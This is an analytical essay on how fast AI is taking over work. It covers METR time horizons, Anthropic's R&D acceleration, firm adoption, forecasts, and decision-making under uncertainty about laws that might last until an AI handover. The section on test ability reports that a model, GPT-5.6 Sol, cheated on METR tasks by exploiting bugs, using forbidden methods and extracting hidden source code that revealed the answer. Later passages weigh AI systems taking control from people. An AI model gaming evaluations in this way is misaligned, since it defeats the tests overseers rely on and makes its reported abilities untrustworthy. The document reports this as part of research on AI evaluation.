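How much the EU's postponement of its high-risk rules matters depends on the pace of the transition. To judge that pace, we need to know how quickly firms and governments are giving work to AI. Researchers have much better figures on how quickly AI systems gain abilities and how much they speed up AI research. Those figures are rising far faster than the amount of work given to AI, but people often quote them as if they measured it.

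### Ability on tests

The best-known measure comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the organisation paid skilled people to attempt most of its hundred-odd tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and timed them. It then gave the same tasks to AI systems and fitted a curve that predicts a system's chance of success from the time a person needs. A system's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, and the system usually finishes several times faster.

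In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks. The horizon was about one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and over five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. Horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered some recent values by up to a fifth, and later estimates of the doubling time were about four months. Horizons grow about 3.6-fold a year if they double every 196 days, eightfold if every four months, and seventeenfold if every 89 days.

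The newest models have become too capable for METR's tasks to measure reliably. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's cheating. The model had exploited bugs or used forbidden methods more often than any public model METR had run in the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

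In November, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adding longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse where success required judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful.

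Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It put the best model at 150 in August 2025 and 167 in September 2026, and estimated that the top score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Ramez Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon at 80 per cent success in METR's data. Fourteen points a year would then mean a doubling about every four months, which agrees with METR's recent trend. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both measures rely mostly on tasks that a computer can mark.

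Naam thinks estimates based on test scores are badly misleading about real work. OpenAI and Google have published data on how often AI succeeds at tasks set by their own staff. From these data he calculates that AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time only on tasks that take people about nine minutes at Google and sixteen at OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. The estimates based on test scores were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. METR had expected some gap, because people who know a project can work perhaps ten times as fast as the newcomers whose times METR uses to measure task length.

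A 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, so if real-world horizons doubled every four months, they would reach today's test-based figure in twenty months. Naam replies that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly than that between June and October. Researchers may have given AI harder tasks as it improved, which would hold down its success rate. But other results support his general point. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) tested models on long tasks from eleven commercially valuable fields, and the best model scored 12 per cent.

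### AI research

AI companies can also use their systems to build the next ones. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index tracks the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic chose the definition, supplied the data, and used its own models to make the ratings. Sarma and colleagues suggested that planners should reconsider their slower scenarios if AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research. Anthropic's August figure was about half that threshold, although leading work under supervision may fall short of automating it.

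A company can automate many tasks without making much faster progress. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite, giving a central estimate just below two and describing a factor above two as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

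The best outside estimate came in November 2026, after METR staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

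Outsiders can't check the reasoning behind that estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists other limitations that METR acknowledged: the index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. A small news site also reports that the speed-up falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers (Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026)). This may mean that part of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals.

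METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. The two claims don't directly contradict each other, because spending also covers staff, data and experiments.

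The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports much higher numbers from informal polls of Anthropic's employees, who estimated that the newest internal model made them about twelve times as productive, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Anthropic also found that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. A twelvefold gain for individuals and a twofold gain for the company could both be roughly right if most of the time between one model and the next is spent on things other than writing code.

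### When would progress sustain itself?

A laboratory's research can speed up without its progress feeding on itself. Anthropic and its competitors also hire more people and buy more chips every year, which would speed up research anyway. Cunningham and colleagues define progress as self-sustaining if its growth rate would still rise as the systems improved, even if those outside inputs stopped growing.

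Their calculation follows one improvement around a loop. A better model makes research more productive. More productive research finds more efficient algorithms, which get more ability out of the same computing power, and this produces a better model. Progress sustains itself if a gain of one point on the Epoch index eventually leads, through this loop, to a further gain of more than one point. In symbols, the condition is

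*r* × *e* × *c* > 1.

Here *e* is the proportional increase in research effort from one extra index point, *r* is the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1 per cent more research effort, and *c* converts the efficiency gain into index points. Cunningham and colleagues set *r* at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year. They set *c* at about 6.5, based on the relationship between computing power and index scores, so a 1 per cent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points. The condition then becomes *e* > 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point has to increase research effort by about 15 per cent.

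They estimate the actual productivity gain per point from two Claude models. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when AI did not clearly make engineers more productive. Anthropic engineers later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is (ln 4)/16, or about 9 per cent per point.

At 9 per cent, one extra point leads to about 0.56 of a point through the loop, then 0.32, then 0.18. These further additions shrink towards zero and total about 1.3 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, which would make the loop even weaker. But they think *e* is rising, so they don't rule out self-sustaining progress in the near future.

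The October staff polls show how quickly the answer could change. If productivity doubled between Mythos 5 and the newest internal model, and the two are less than 4.5 index points apart, then *e* was above 0.15 over that interval. The polls are too weak to establish this, and research effort includes experiments as well as staff time. Still, the feedback loop could easily be much stronger at the end of the 16-point range than on average across it.

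Even a loop that passes the threshold may not stay above it. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. If that process came to need almost no computing power, the total would fall by about half, and progress would then stall until something improved the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. Shortages of chips for experiments, or of human judgement about which ideas are worth trying, could have a similar effect.

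METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress at Anthropic within twelve months, but it wasn't confident and had changed its view several times during the investigation. The blogger thezvi wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors without people, less than a year away. The extrapolation assumes that the feedback loop of AI speeding up AI research keeps getting stronger, and Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of what might prevent that.

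The condition includes only the abilities that help with AI research. Cunningham and colleagues call these "narrow", and distinguish them from the "broad" abilities that raise economic output. AI can practise finding faster algorithms in a closed loop because a computer can check the result at once, whereas a hospital's reorganisation takes much longer to check. A laboratory's progress could therefore sustain itself without a similar acceleration in the rest of the economy, although Cunningham and colleagues think some narrow advances might later lead to broad ones.

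### Firms

The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI. About 18 per cent said yes in November 2025 and 22 per cent in July 2026. If the share kept rising by six points a year, half of all firms would use AI by early 2031. But new technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve. If the odds that a firm uses AI kept growing at their recent rate, the share would reach half around the end of 2029 and 90 per cent in about 2035.

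Either path would be quick for a technology of this kind, but a firm counts as using AI even if it uses it for very little. A bakery that writes its advertisements with a chatbot counts as much as an insurer that settles most claims automatically. The handover requires AI to do most of the work, which could happen long after nearly every firm uses it for something.

In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks), up from 27 per cent a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent.

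The pace looks faster when measured by sales. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in the first months of 2026. That growth started from a small base, and a few customers who spend heavily, such as software firms, could account for much of it, so revenue can multiply several times while most workplaces hardly change.

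A study by MIT FutureTech, a research group, asked whether automation is likely to hit workers in sudden waves or as a rising tide. According to Murray's *How will AI automation hit*, experienced workers gave more than 60,000 ratings of AI's answers to over 6,000 text-based tasks from ordinary jobs. AI did a minimally sufficient job, without edits, on roughly 50 to 75 per cent of the tasks. Its success rate fell by only six or seven percentage points when tasks were ten times as long. AI was thus improving at short and long tasks together, which the researchers call a rising tide.

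Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate on tasks that take a person an hour and a half rose from 60 to just over 70 per cent. This seemingly gradual improvement can look explosive when measured by task length. If success falls by 6.5 percentage points with each tenfold increase in task length, a ten-point improvement raises the length at which AI succeeds 60 per cent of the time about 35-fold, from an hour and a half to about 52 hours. This means the length doubles every three months, close to METR's fastest estimate.

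An employer who gives AI the same tasks every year would notice the ten-point gain, while someone tracking task lengths would see a 35-fold jump. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no scale of AI ability has equal steps the way the Celsius scale does. If so, a steep line on one chart isn't enough to show that AI is improving suddenly. The success rate on real jobs seems more relevant than task length to how long the transition takes, because a firm will keep checking the work of any employee or machine that fails three times in ten.

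The study gave AI all the information it needed for each task, but real workers often have to find that information themselves. The tasks were also purely text-based, so the results don't cover jobs like nursing or roofing.

### Governments

None of these measures covers political work directly. Kan and colleagues left government out of their test because they expected the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from other fields. The closest evidence is on legal work. Every model scored zero on the legal tasks in Kan and colleagues' test (Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*), and in the MIT study AI succeeded on fewer than half of text-based legal tasks. The tests differ greatly in difficulty, but both suggest that AI is weaker at legal work than at many other kinds.

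These results still measure only what AI can do. How far it has taken over political work depends on its authority, meaning whether officials may overrule the system and how often they do. American agencies have to list their uses of AI, but the number of entries is a poor measure of that authority. A benefits office that decides a million claims with one program has one entry, while an agency with forty chatbots that draft letters may have forty.

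It would be useful to track over time the shares of benefit claims that AI decides without an official's review, new legislation that it drafts, and military targets that it selects, along with how often people reject its choices. The figures on tests, research and business adoption can't substitute for these. The shares alone wouldn't show how much control people had given up, because a parliament could let AI draft every bill and still debate and amend each one, while an army could give up control of its most important decisions by automating a single step.

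### What do the forecasters predict?

Many of the forecasts of AI progress that seem to disagree by decades are about different events. *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, forecasts AI's ability to do software work. According to Naam, it predicted that AI would complete software tasks several months long by late 2026 and more than a year long by the end of 2027. The group has since updated its forecasts.

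A September 2026 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki, Jack Clark and others reports tentative extrapolations in which AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had separately estimated a 60 per cent chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028.

In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about a far more demanding event, AI outperforming 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree this had happened before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median date was 2050, and that of the "superforecasters", people with a strong record of prediction, was 2047.

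In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor instead expect the transition to take decades, partly because each of its four stages has its own delays. The stages are the invention of new methods, the building of products, early adoption by users, and the slower adaptation of organisations and laws. A language model, for instance, is an invention, and a code editor built on it is a product. Narayanan and Kapoor also think tests of a model can't show whether products built on it are useful.

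| Forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, original scenario | AI completes software tasks that take a person over a year | End of 2027 |
| Hinton, Bengio and others | AI automates research projects that take months | Mid-2028, tentatively |
| Clark | An AI system could build its own successor | 60 per cent chance by the end of 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI outperforms 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050, if before 2100 |
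| Narayanan and Kapoor | AI transforms the economy and society | Over decades |

All five forecasts could be right. AI might automate months-long research projects in 2028, fail to match the best nurse managers or diplomats until 2050, and still be changing how ministries work in 2060. None of the forecasts gives a date for the handover, which also requires AI to do most political work. The forecasters do disagree about how much a speedup in AI research would accelerate everything that follows.

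### A fast laboratory and a slow handover

Suppose at the earlier pace of research, companies would need ten years to build AI that could do most work, and firms and governments would then need twenty-five more to reorganise around it, for a total of thirty-five years. Doubling the speed of research reduces the total to thirty, and a tenfold speed-up reduces it to twenty-six. In reality the stages overlap, but faster research alone can't remove the time people spend rewriting contracts, retraining staff and settling who is liable for mistakes. It also can't do much to shorten physical tests, which took the most intelligent agents in Luuk's simulations just as long as the others.

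Progress in AI laboratories could become sudden while the handover of work to AI stays gradual, and the figures from 2026 fit this fairly well. Anthropic's pace of progress roughly doubled within about a year. The share of American firms using AI at all rose by four percentage points in the eight months to July.

The change could take less than twenty-five years, however, because AI systems might write the new software, train the staff and draft the contracts. New companies might also start with AI doing nearly everything and take customers from older firms, so the economy could change without most existing firms ever reorganising. Governments face no such competition at home, since nobody can set up a rival tax office. But they do compete with other countries, and a general who sees a foreign army using AI to make decisions in seconds may adopt it before parliament finishes its review.

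## Why is it hard to be confident about the answer?

Suppose somebody claims that a sudden transition will lock in a privacy law from 2026, and that this will be good. That claim depends on six others. The handover has to happen, and the transition leading up to it has to be sudden. The law has to survive until then. Whoever sets up the AI systems has to build the law into them in a form that lasts. The law has to make a difference, which it won't if a later parliament would have passed the same one anyway. And the difference has to be good, in a way that people could foresee in 2026.

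Somebody could find each of these claims likely and still have to reject the whole.

| Chance of each claim, given the ones before it | Chance that all six are true |
|---|---|
| 95% | 74% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 80% | 26% |
| 70% | 12% |
| 50% | 1.6% |

Multiplying the probabilities of each step in an argument can make almost any conclusion look improbable. One way to get a low estimate is to split a single step into five and still give each one an 80 per cent chance. Also, if the question is only whether a law will last, a sudden transition shouldn't be treated as a required step, because the law can survive a gradual transition too. Suppose a sudden transition has a 60 per cent chance, and the law has an 86 per cent chance of surviving a sudden transition and a 30 per cent chance of surviving a gradual one. Multiplying 60 per cent by 86 per cent gives about 52 per cent, but the law's overall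 chance of surviving is about 64 per cent, because the gradual case adds another 12 percentage points.

The claims also depend on one another, so multiplying their average probabilities can give the wrong answer. Suppose half of all new laws are popular. A popular law has a 90 per cent chance of surviving until the handover and, if it survives, a 90 per cent chance that people want to build it into AI systems. For an unpopular law, both chances are 10 per cent. The chance that a new law both survives and is wanted in AI systems is then 41 per cent, because most of the laws that survive are popular. Multiplying the average for each step, which is 50 per cent, would give only 25 per cent.

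Contingency has the opposite effect, since another parliament would probably have passed a popular law anyway. If a popular law has a 10 per cent chance of making a difference and an unpopular one has a 90 per cent chance, only 9 per cent of laws both survive and make a difference. Multiplying the averages would again give 25 per cent. So the table is useful as a warning against overconfidence, but it is a poor way to calculate the chance for any particular law.

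### Guessing the pace

Forecasters disagree about timelines partly because they predict different events. But Sarma and colleagues note that even people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. They also cite a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity's survival, in which superforecasters and subject experts still disagreed substantially after discussing the risks of AI for months.

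The forecasts also move a lot. Between surveys in 2022 and 2023, AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, and their date for the full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier. The median date for AGI on Metaculus fell from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, although the site's definition of AGI is easier to meet than many others. Most of this movement has been toward earlier dates, which might mean that forecasters are learning something. But nobody has a track record on AGI, because none of the forecast dates has arrived yet.

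These forecasts are all about dates, and there is even less evidence about pace. METR warns in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) that its model doesn't predict what happens after AI takes over AI research. The model treats software engineering and "research taste", the judgement of which ideas are worth trying, as a single skill. If superhuman taste made AI development vastly more efficient, progress after that point could be faster than the model implies.

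How quickly a very capable AI would spread through firms and governments is harder still to predict. Sarma and colleagues think it may be impossible to settle this bit by bit, and that people may have to watch how much regulators, liability rules and reluctant organisations slow the spread of systems far more capable than today's, by which time the transition would be well under way. People's impressions of how much AI helps them aren't much use either. In an experiment by METR, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer when they used early-2025 AI tools, but believed the tools had made them 20 per cent faster. The tools have improved since, but people could still misjudge their effect.

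### Soon and sudden may go together

The date of a handover doesn't determine the pace of the transition, since a handover in 2096 could come at the end of a three-year transition or a forty-year one. But the date and the pace probably share some causes, so evidence about one should shift our estimate of the other.

Davidson's model shows one way this could happen. As he explains in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, the same model produces estimates of both when AGI arrives and how fast AI improves around that time. His full report, for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, breaks effective compute into three factors:

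effective compute = quality of software × calculations per dollar × dollars spent.

Since the factors multiply, their growth rates add. Faster growth in any of them makes the transition start sooner and take less time. Suppose AI starts to take over work once developers train it with 1,000 times today's effective compute, and can do most work at 10 million times. If effective compute grows tenfold every year, the transition starts in three years and takes four. If it grows tenfold every four years, the transition starts in twelve years and takes sixteen.

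How much AI speeds up AI research matters too. *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, the group that produced *AI 2027*, describes a single model of dates and takeoff. It put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model did, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. A smaller speed-up would probably also slow the transition after coding is automated.

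It seems more likely than not that an earlier transition to advanced AI would also be faster, but nobody knows how strong this link is, and it could run in the opposite direction. Suppose AI stalls for thirty years because one idea is missing, while chips keep getting cheaper. When somebody has the idea, companies can immediately apply it at enormous scale, so the transition is both late and sudden.

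Suppose the handover is equally likely to come in 30 years or in 70, and that the chance of a sudden transition is 70 per cent in the first case and 30 per cent in the second. The overall chance of a sudden transition is then 50 per cent. A discovery that ruled out the earlier date would lower this to 30 per cent, even if the discovery had nothing to do with pace.

Suppose a law has an erosion rate of 0.03 a year, however fast society changes. In this example, it has a 32 per cent chance of surviving until the handover if the transition is sudden and a 21 per cent chance if it is gradual. The chance is higher in the sudden case only because sudden transitions tend to come sooner. Someone who compared the two figures without knowing the dates could easily conclude that speed itself protects laws.

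### Two precedents

Even with a perfect forecast of the pace, we wouldn't know how that pace affects earlier decisions. Nobody has measured how the erosion of earlier decisions' effects depends on speed in any comparable transition, and the studies of German towns and of ancestral climates don't answer the question.

The only two close analogues are the adoption of farming and industrialisation, and we can't learn much from two cases. Suppose both had preserved most of the institutions that came before them, though as far as anyone can tell they didn't. The formula for the Pólya urn can also be used to estimate a probability from a few cases, if every probability seemed equally likely beforehand. After two successes in two tries, it gives a third gradual transition a (2 + 1)/(2 + 2), or 75 per cent, chance of doing the same. But the true probability could easily be anywhere from 29 to 99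 per cent (the central 95 per cent interval).

For a sudden transition, the same rule gives 50 per cent, with a range from 2.5 to 97.5 per cent, because there have been no cases. Counting farming and industrialisation as two separate cases is also generous, since industrialisation began in societies that farming had already shaped.

### A near tie that means very little

The survival table worked out earlier had three rows, in which faster change raises the erosion rate not at all, in proportion, or more than in proportion. Someone with no idea which row is right might give each of them a weight of one third. A law's chance of surviving a five-year transition is then

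(0.86 + 0.55 + 0.67)/3 = 0.69,

and its chance of surviving a forty-year one is

(0.30 + 0.55 + 0.95)/3 = 0.60.

Pace can matter a great deal even though the average difference is small. The sudden transition is ahead by 56 percentage points in the top row and behind by 28 in the bottom row, and these differences partly cancel in the average. The small average difference may therefore reflect uncertainty about which row applies.

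The nine-point gap is also too sensitive to the choice of constants and weights to be reliable. If the constant *k* in the bottom row is 10 instead of 2, the averages become 0.51 for the sudden transition and 0.54 for the gradual one, so the order reverses. With the original constants, giving the bottom row twice the weight of the top row makes the two averages equal.

The result of using equal weights depends on how one divides up the possibilities, so equal weighting isn't a neutral choice. The philosopher Hilary Greaves illustrates this familiar problem in *Cluelessness* (2016) with a book that someone is about to take from a shelf. If the possibilities are "red" and "not red", the chance of red seems to be a half. If they are red, blue, yellow and so on, it seems to be much lower. The same problem affects the rows of the table. Elections and retirements both happen at their own speed,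 so one could list them as separate possibilities and count the top row twice. The averages would then become 0.74 and 0.53, and the gap would more than double without any new information about laws or AI.

### Little feedback

Someone who predicts in 2026 that a law will last until the handover may wait decades for the result, whereas a bad weather forecaster finds out within weeks. Even a known result would settle little, because it is a single case. If one theory implied an 86 per cent chance that the law would survive and another implied 30 per cent, its survival would favour the first theory by less than three to one.

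In his 2018 talk, Garfinkel stressed that people who try to influence the very long run can't easily tell how well they are doing, because the long run hasn't happened yet. He didn't expect outside criticism to make up for this. Sceptical AI researchers generally don't take the time to go through the arguments and explain where they disagree, and non-experts may worry about sounding ignorant.

Some feedback arrives earlier, since anyone can estimate the chance that a parliament repeals a law next year and then check. But those checks only test the erosion rate in fairly ordinary years, and a long record of stability can mislead. Garfinkel told Lempel and colleagues that states seem to have some sort of half-life, citing Egypt, which was a dominant power for thousands of years but whose ancient culture now has little influence on the world. An Egyptian official in 1500 BC, looking back on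 well over a thousand years of pharaohs, could reasonably have thought the arrangement was permanent.

Garfinkel also warned of "justification drift", in which a community stays as interested in a subject as ever while its reasons for being interested keep changing. He compared it to a car's "check engine" light because it may be a sign of motivated reasoning.

Arguments about pace make it easy to keep a conclusion while changing the reason for it. When a sudden transition looks likely, a law's supporters can say the law will last because nobody will have time to repeal it. If the evidence then points to a gradual transition, they can say it will last because later institutions will build on it. Both arguments have some merit. But if the supporters use whichever one suits the latest forecast, no forecast could change their minds. It would help if they wrote down in advance what evidence would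 make them less confident.

A conclusion can be right even if someone's reasons for it have changed. Garfinkel got into the field by reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. By 2020 he had serious doubts about the book's central arguments, but he still thought AI was among the best things to work on, partly because so few people were doing it. His own test gave him reason to be unusually critical of that view, though it may well have been right.

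### Lasting, but for better or worse?

Even if a law passed every test of persistence, people might not know whether its effects were good. In his 2018 talk, Garfinkel said it was hard even to judge what one would want to lock in. A feature of society that stays fixed while the rest of the world changes dramatically may turn out to do harm.

Greaves distinguishes two versions of this worry and considers one of them harmless. If you help an old lady across the road, you slightly delay other people. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and the delay will change which child they conceive. That child's actions will have effects for thousands of years. All these effects probably don't cancel out. Suppose each one is like a coin toss that adds or subtracts one unit of good. After 10,000 tosses, the total is typically about 80 units away from zero, and this distance grows with the square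 root of the number of tosses.

Greaves argues that the unpredictable long-term effects of helping an old lady needn't affect the decision to help her. For every story in which helping her leads to a murderous dictator in the next century, there is an equally plausible one in which *not* helping her does, so these effects cancel in expectation even though the actual effects don't.

"Complex cluelessness," as she calls it, is more troubling. It arises when there are some reasons to think that one option will tend to have much better long-run effects, other reasons to think the same of the alternative, and no clear way to weigh them. Her main example is a charity that hands out mosquito nets, which charity evaluators rate very highly because it prevents young children from dying of malaria. But saving children also affects the size of the population for generations, and there are reasonable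 arguments both that this is good and that it is bad. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so one can't assume that they cancel out.

Many decisions about AI seem to have this structure. For example, a constitutional rule that AI systems may never own property might keep land and money under human control after most people have lost their jobs. But if some AI systems turn out to have interests that matter morally, the rule could also deny them any independence for as long as the constitution lasts. The longer the rule lasts, the more it matters which effect is larger.

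Some invented numbers show how the uncertainty can leave even the sign open. Say that the rule does one unit of good if AI systems have no such interests, and three units of harm if they do. If *q* is the probability that they do, the rule's expected value is

(1 − *q*) − 3*q* = 1 − 4*q*,

which is positive only if *q* is below 0.25. Someone who can't narrow *q* down any further than "between 0.1 and 0.5" gets an expected value anywhere between +0.6 and −1.

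Greaves explores the idea that in such cases a rational person should hold a whole range of probabilities instead of picking one. What the person should do then depends on a further rule. On a liberal rule, an option is acceptable unless some alternative is better on every probability in the range, so either adopting or rejecting the ban on AI property would be acceptable. On a restrictive rule, neither would be. On a third rule, there is no fact about which is acceptable, and Greaves thinks this comes closest to explaining why such decisions feel so uncomfortable. Andreas Mogensen's *Maximal Cluelessness* develops the liberal rule and argues that it is in tension with many of the priorities that effective altruists have proposed, because the indirect effects of our actions are so important and so hard to assess.

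Greaves isn't sure how serious the problem is. A sceptic might say that a rational person just settles on some probability and acts on it. She also points out that choosing a job or deciding whether to have children involves the same kind of conflicting reasons, yet most people make these choices without becoming paralysed. Perhaps decisions about mosquito nets or constitutions shouldn't paralyse them either.

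### Are some outcomes easier to judge?

One response is to concentrate on effects whose direction is clearer. Friederich, in a 2025 article in the philosophy journal *Ergo*, says Greaves suggests choosing projects that aim at the long term from the start. Friederich draws on the philosopher David Lewis's distinction between sensitive and insensitive causation. A cause is sensitive if slightly different background circumstances would have prevented it from having its effect. A law that improves AI judges through voters' habits and three later elections is a very sensitive cause, while deflecting an asteroid that would have killed everyone is a much less sensitive one.

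Extinction looks like the easiest case, but MacAskill's Forethought essay on path dependence argues that a future without humans might not be empty. Believing that a future with civilisation is better in expectation than an empty one is therefore not quite enough to conclude that preventing extinction is good for the long run. If people died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If no species on Earth did, he puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe at around 50 per cent.

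If both chances are one half, there is only a 25 per cent chance that this part of the universe would stay empty. If the replacements would be as good as we are, preventing human extinction is worth 75 per cent less than it first seemed. It is still worth a lot, but only if the replacements wouldn't be much *better* than us.

MacAskill makes a similar point about AI systems taking control from people. The AI systems would probably build a civilisation of their own, so to call the takeover bad for the long run, one has to judge that civilisation worse than ours. MacAskill suspects that most of his readers would judge it worse. But he sees no strong reason to allow that judgement while insisting that nobody can say whether a world dominated by the United States would be better or worse than one dominated by China. One could reply that human-led futures resemble one another far more than they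 resemble an AI-led one. MacAskill answers that human-led futures could still differ enormously in value.

A global dictatorship seems easier to judge. MacAskill expects a dictator to be more sadistic, narcissistic and psychopathic than the average person. He also thinks a dictatorship would lose the benefits of compromise between people with different moral views.

Even if we are sure that an outcome is bad, we may not know which laws prevent it. A surveillance law might help the police catch people planning a coup, or it might give a future dictator the tools to stay in power. Suppose we are 90 per cent sure that less risk of dictatorship is good for the long run, but only 60 per cent sure that the law reduces the risk rather than increasing it. The law is then good for the long run if we are right on both counts or wrong on both, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 58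 per cent. If we were certain that less risk of dictatorship is good, this would rise only to 60 per cent.

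## What should people do when they do not know the pace?

A foundation that funds AI policy work can't wait until the pace of the transition is known, because much of it may be over by then. It has to choose now between plans suited to a transition in five years and plans suited to one in thirty. Some people argue for focusing on the early case, because few others are preparing for it and the risk of AI systems taking control from people is greater if advanced AI comes soon.

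Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a self-described rough research note, disputes this. It compares three dates by which companies might fully automate AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. "Leverage" here means the impact a strategy would have if a given date turned out to be right, regardless of how likely that date is.

The note divides impact into two kinds. People can reduce the risk of an AI takeover, which is worth the reduction in risk multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover. Or they can improve the future that follows if no takeover happens, which is worth the improvement multiplied by the chance of avoiding a takeover. The usual argument for the early case includes how much risk people could remove but leaves out how good the future would be without a takeover.

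Two contributors estimated how good that future would be for each date. They multiplied together the chances that the world avoids rule by fewer than 20 people, avoids other catastrophes, gives power to people with good enough values, and then avoids serious mistakes in moral reflection and bargaining.

| AI research automated by the end of | First estimate | Second estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
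| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

Both put 2035 highest. An early date makes extreme concentration of power more likely, while a late one makes it more likely that an authoritarian China leads. By these figures, work to prevent takeover has to remove about 1.3 to 1.5 times as much risk in the 2027 case as in the 2035 case to be equally valuable. Forethought thinks researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well manage that, but funders probably can't, because large sums take time to spend well. For work that would make the future better if no takeover happens, it tentatively favours focusing on dates more than ten years away, since a takeover seems less likely then.

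The numbers are weak evidence, so the ranking is less sound than the point about multiplying. The first contributor's figures for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not 0.14, and both contributors say they might have put 2027 highest on a different day.

### The case for preparing for an early date

Preparations that begin in 2035 would be too late for a handover in 2031 but could still be in time for one in 2056. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argues that uncertainty about when risks will arrive is a reason to favor earlier work, and work on risks that might come early. One reason is that effort on a problem tends to grow, and each extra year of work adds less than the one before.

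Suppose 100 people work on a problem this year, their number grows by 20 per cent a year, and the value of one more person-year is inversely proportional to the total done before the deadline. If the deadline is three years away, the total will be 364 person-years. If it is thirty years away, the total will be about 118,000. An extra person-year now is therefore worth about 325 times as much with the three-year deadline. Even if that deadline has only a 5 per cent chance, it accounts for about 94 per cent of the extra person-year's expected value.

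This seems to me the best argument for preparing for an early date, but it assumes that today's work only adds to a total. Some preparation for a late date also has to start now. Forethought's examples include building up AI safety research in China and supporting candidates for junior political offices, who may hold senior offices by 2045. Effort can also compound. Forethought says the effective altruism community has historically grown by 10 to 25 per cent a year. If that growth continued, the community would be two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027.

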